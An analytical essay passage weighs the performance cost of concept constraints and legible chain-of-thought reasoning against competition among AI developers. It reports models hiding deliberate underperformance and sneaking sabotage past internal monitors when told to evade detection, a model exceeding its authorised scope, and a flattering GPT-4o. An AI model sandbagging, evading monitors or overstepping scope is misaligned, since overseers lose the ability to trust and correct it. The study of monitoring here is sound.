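Steerling-8B's concept module uses about 3% of the model's compute. If that were its only effect, it would delay a developer by about a week. The delay from a higher loss is less certain. A 1% higher loss corresponds to a delay of about five weeks under the simple scaling law used earlier, but at a loss of 2.2 nats, the curve with an irreducible floor gives about three months.

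By Epoch's count, a model stays at the top of its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for a median of about seven weeks. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.24 in seven weeks. A constraint that required 20% more compute would therefore use up most of a typical lead, and one that doubled the compute would put the developer several months behind. The delay would not grow with each generation as long as the constraint raised compute by the same factor.

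This conversion assumes that compute limits the developer, which is often not the case. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. A developer with spare compute could give the constrained model a larger training run, spending more money instead of waiting. Better algorithms would also shorten the delay, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss.

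Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. In his figures, as given by IT之家, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss (about 0.904 for the first two and 0.902 for o3) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A developer might therefore make up for a constraint's effect on pretraining with more reinforcement learning, unless the constraint also made that stage less effective.

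Still, small differences in loss matter at the frontier. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematics problems that the company had been posing to its models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Raising the later model's loss by 3% would add about 0.023, or about 15% of the difference in loss between the two models. The test set comes from OpenAI's own code, so losses on it can't be compared directly with those of Guide Labs' models.

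### Legible reasoning as a precedent

Gao and colleagues, who developed weight-sparse training, consider it too expensive for frontier models and call the resulting models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They suggest building a series of weight-sparse models for study, up to the level of GPT-3. Training GPT-3, which was released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If weight-sparse training still needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary training at that size, a weight-sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which could be as much as a leading model of 2026 takes.

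Developers have more experience with another kind of legibility. Reasoning models write a chain of thought in ordinary language before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of deception or cheating. This isn't a concept constraint, because nothing makes the model's internal variables match human concepts. But keeping the chain of thought informative can also reduce capability, and OpenAI has had to decide how much capability it is willing to give up.

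For *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasons for longer can match the capability of a large one that reasons briefly, and its chain of thought makes its behavior easier to predict, but it needs more compute at inference. Using the same compute for longer reasoning by the large model would give slightly more capability but less monitorability. OpenAI calls the capability given up for monitorability a monitorability tax and writes that "it may become necessary to pay such a tax" as models improve, but it does not commit to doing so. The estimate is preliminary because OpenAI trained each model only once and tested capability on the same kinds of task as in training.

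In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can better control what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to avoid detection, it could hide deliberate underperformance on tests and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the drop "substantial". OpenAI also judged Astra to be better aligned than Sol, which presumably made the lower monitorability easier to accept.

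Astra's architecture may have contributed. It includes a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything, so some of its reasoning never appears as text. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less compute. On Leike's scale, forgoing that saving would be a performance tax of 100% to 900%. Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, which would mean the company gave up some efficiency, but he did not say how much.

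Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". Two months later he was a senior author of *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). He and his coauthors found that a lower pretraining loss and some architectural changes both help models reason without writing out their steps. They concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6.2 Astra, fit this pattern. Its system card, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

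The disagreement inside OpenAI is harder to interpret. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers who had raised concerns about legibility, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to their raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute its account.

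OpenAI's releases suggest that it values legible reasoning but will deploy a more capable model even if its reasoning is less legible. A concept constraint would probably be harder to defend inside a company, because developers would have to justify the lost performance from the start. They got legible reasoning as a by-product of having models write out steps, which improved performance.

### Costs accepted for other reasons

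Developers have accepted delays when a model misbehaved or posed a security risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had missed, and later restored limited access. In August OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security rules. It also suspended some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). That model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. By November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

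These delays are short compared with most of those in the table. A two-week halt to all work would be equivalent to a compute factor of about 1.06, and a one-month release delay to a factor of about 1.14. OpenAI also monitors all use of Astra in which the model operates software tools, including use by customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost", though it gives no figure.

These measures differ from a concept constraint in when the developer has to decide. OpenAI paused work after it had seen a failure or identified a specific danger, and it can adjust its monitoring from week to week. A developer has to choose a concept constraint before the main training run, when it doesn't yet know whether the unconstrained model would cause trouble.

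Anthropic's record is also mixed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that it has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term disadvantages, but says that at other times it does not. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that applied the same rule to concept constraints would rarely adopt a constraint that delayed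 it by months, since a typical lead lasts weeks.

### Competition and the alternatives

Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to another. He gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He cautions that the products differed in other ways too.

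Alignment training for InstructGPT, by contrast, improved performance for most uses, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to do it. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size, and in one comparison people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A concept constraint could spread in the same way if it gave customers something they wanted.

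*Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, revised 2026) reports that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs in Guide Labs' Steerling-8B cut those outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than training on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. Adebayo is the company's chief executive, and 29% would still be far too high for most products. But if the result holds for larger models, cheaper safety training could offset part of the cost of forcing models to use human concepts.

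Developers can also leave a model unconstrained and try to interpret it afterwards, which avoids any loss of performance. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Gao and colleagues also aimed to interpret an ordinary model, by linking a small sparse model to it.

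Adebayo compares interpreting finished models to reading tea leaves. He shows that 15 methods for highlighting the parts of an image a network relies on gave plausible pictures even after researchers replaced the network's last layer with random numbers. He also cites work in which partly random sparse autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on several tests. These are serious problems for those tools, but other evidence is more favourable to interpreting finished models. In the spider-and-ant test on Claude, for example, changing an internal representation changed the answer, so the researchers had found something the model used.

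Developers may not need to understand a model's internals to sell it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, concludes that interpretability has so far contributed little to safety, although he is optimistic about the long run. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, OpenAI discovered the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely first on large teams trying to make the model fail. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects such tests to stop working as the stakes rise. While the tests still work, a developer has little commercial reason to accept a slower or weaker model to get readable concepts.

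### Where someone might pay

The commercial case is strongest where a decision has to be explained. Adebayo points to job screening, clinical assistance and legal work. US law already requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

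Such rules don't require anyone to use a concept constraint. A bank can explain a refusal with a small model that uses a few meaningful variables, and in Rudin's experience such models are often as accurate as opaque ones on tabular data. A hospital could use a bottleneck model trained for one kind of x-ray. Regulated industries may therefore support specialised constrained models without changing how frontier developers train their general ones. That would change if customers wanted a general model for these decisions and regulators rejected explanations produced after the fact.

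A developer might also accept a constraint for a model it doesn't sell. Leike's example is AI systems that do alignment research, which don't have to compete for customers. Suppose this research would normally use 1% as much compute as developing the next model. A performance tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a company might accept. Leike thinks that even a tenfold or hundredfold tax could be acceptable here. This works only if more compute can make up for the constraint, and it can't if the research needs ideas that the model's concepts cannot express. Delay would also matter, because the research has to keep pace with the systems it is meant to make safe.

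### Agreements among developers

If every developer accepted the same restriction, none would lose customers because of it. OpenAI called in September 2026 for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November he proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

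Such a limit would make a concept constraint easier for developers to accept. Suppose all developers stopped at a loss of 0.76, and a constrained model needed twice the compute to get there. Its developer would reach the limit about five months late, but the others would have stopped there, so the lasting disadvantage would be the higher cost of training and running the model. If the constraint also gave people a reliable way to monitor the model, it might help meet the condition for raising the limit. The limit would help only if the concepts could carry enough information for the constrained model to reach it.

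Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but doubts that loss would work well as the limit. Developers could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning without crossing that limit, and a constrained model could fall behind at that stage instead. According to IT之家, he also warns that developers might manipulate the measure, and that more reinforcement learning with flawed rewards could make models less aligned. He would combine several measures, including capability benchmarks for finished models, outside auditors and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. If models that failed the evasion tests could not be released, those tests would give developers a more direct reason to give up some performance for legibility than a limit on loss would.
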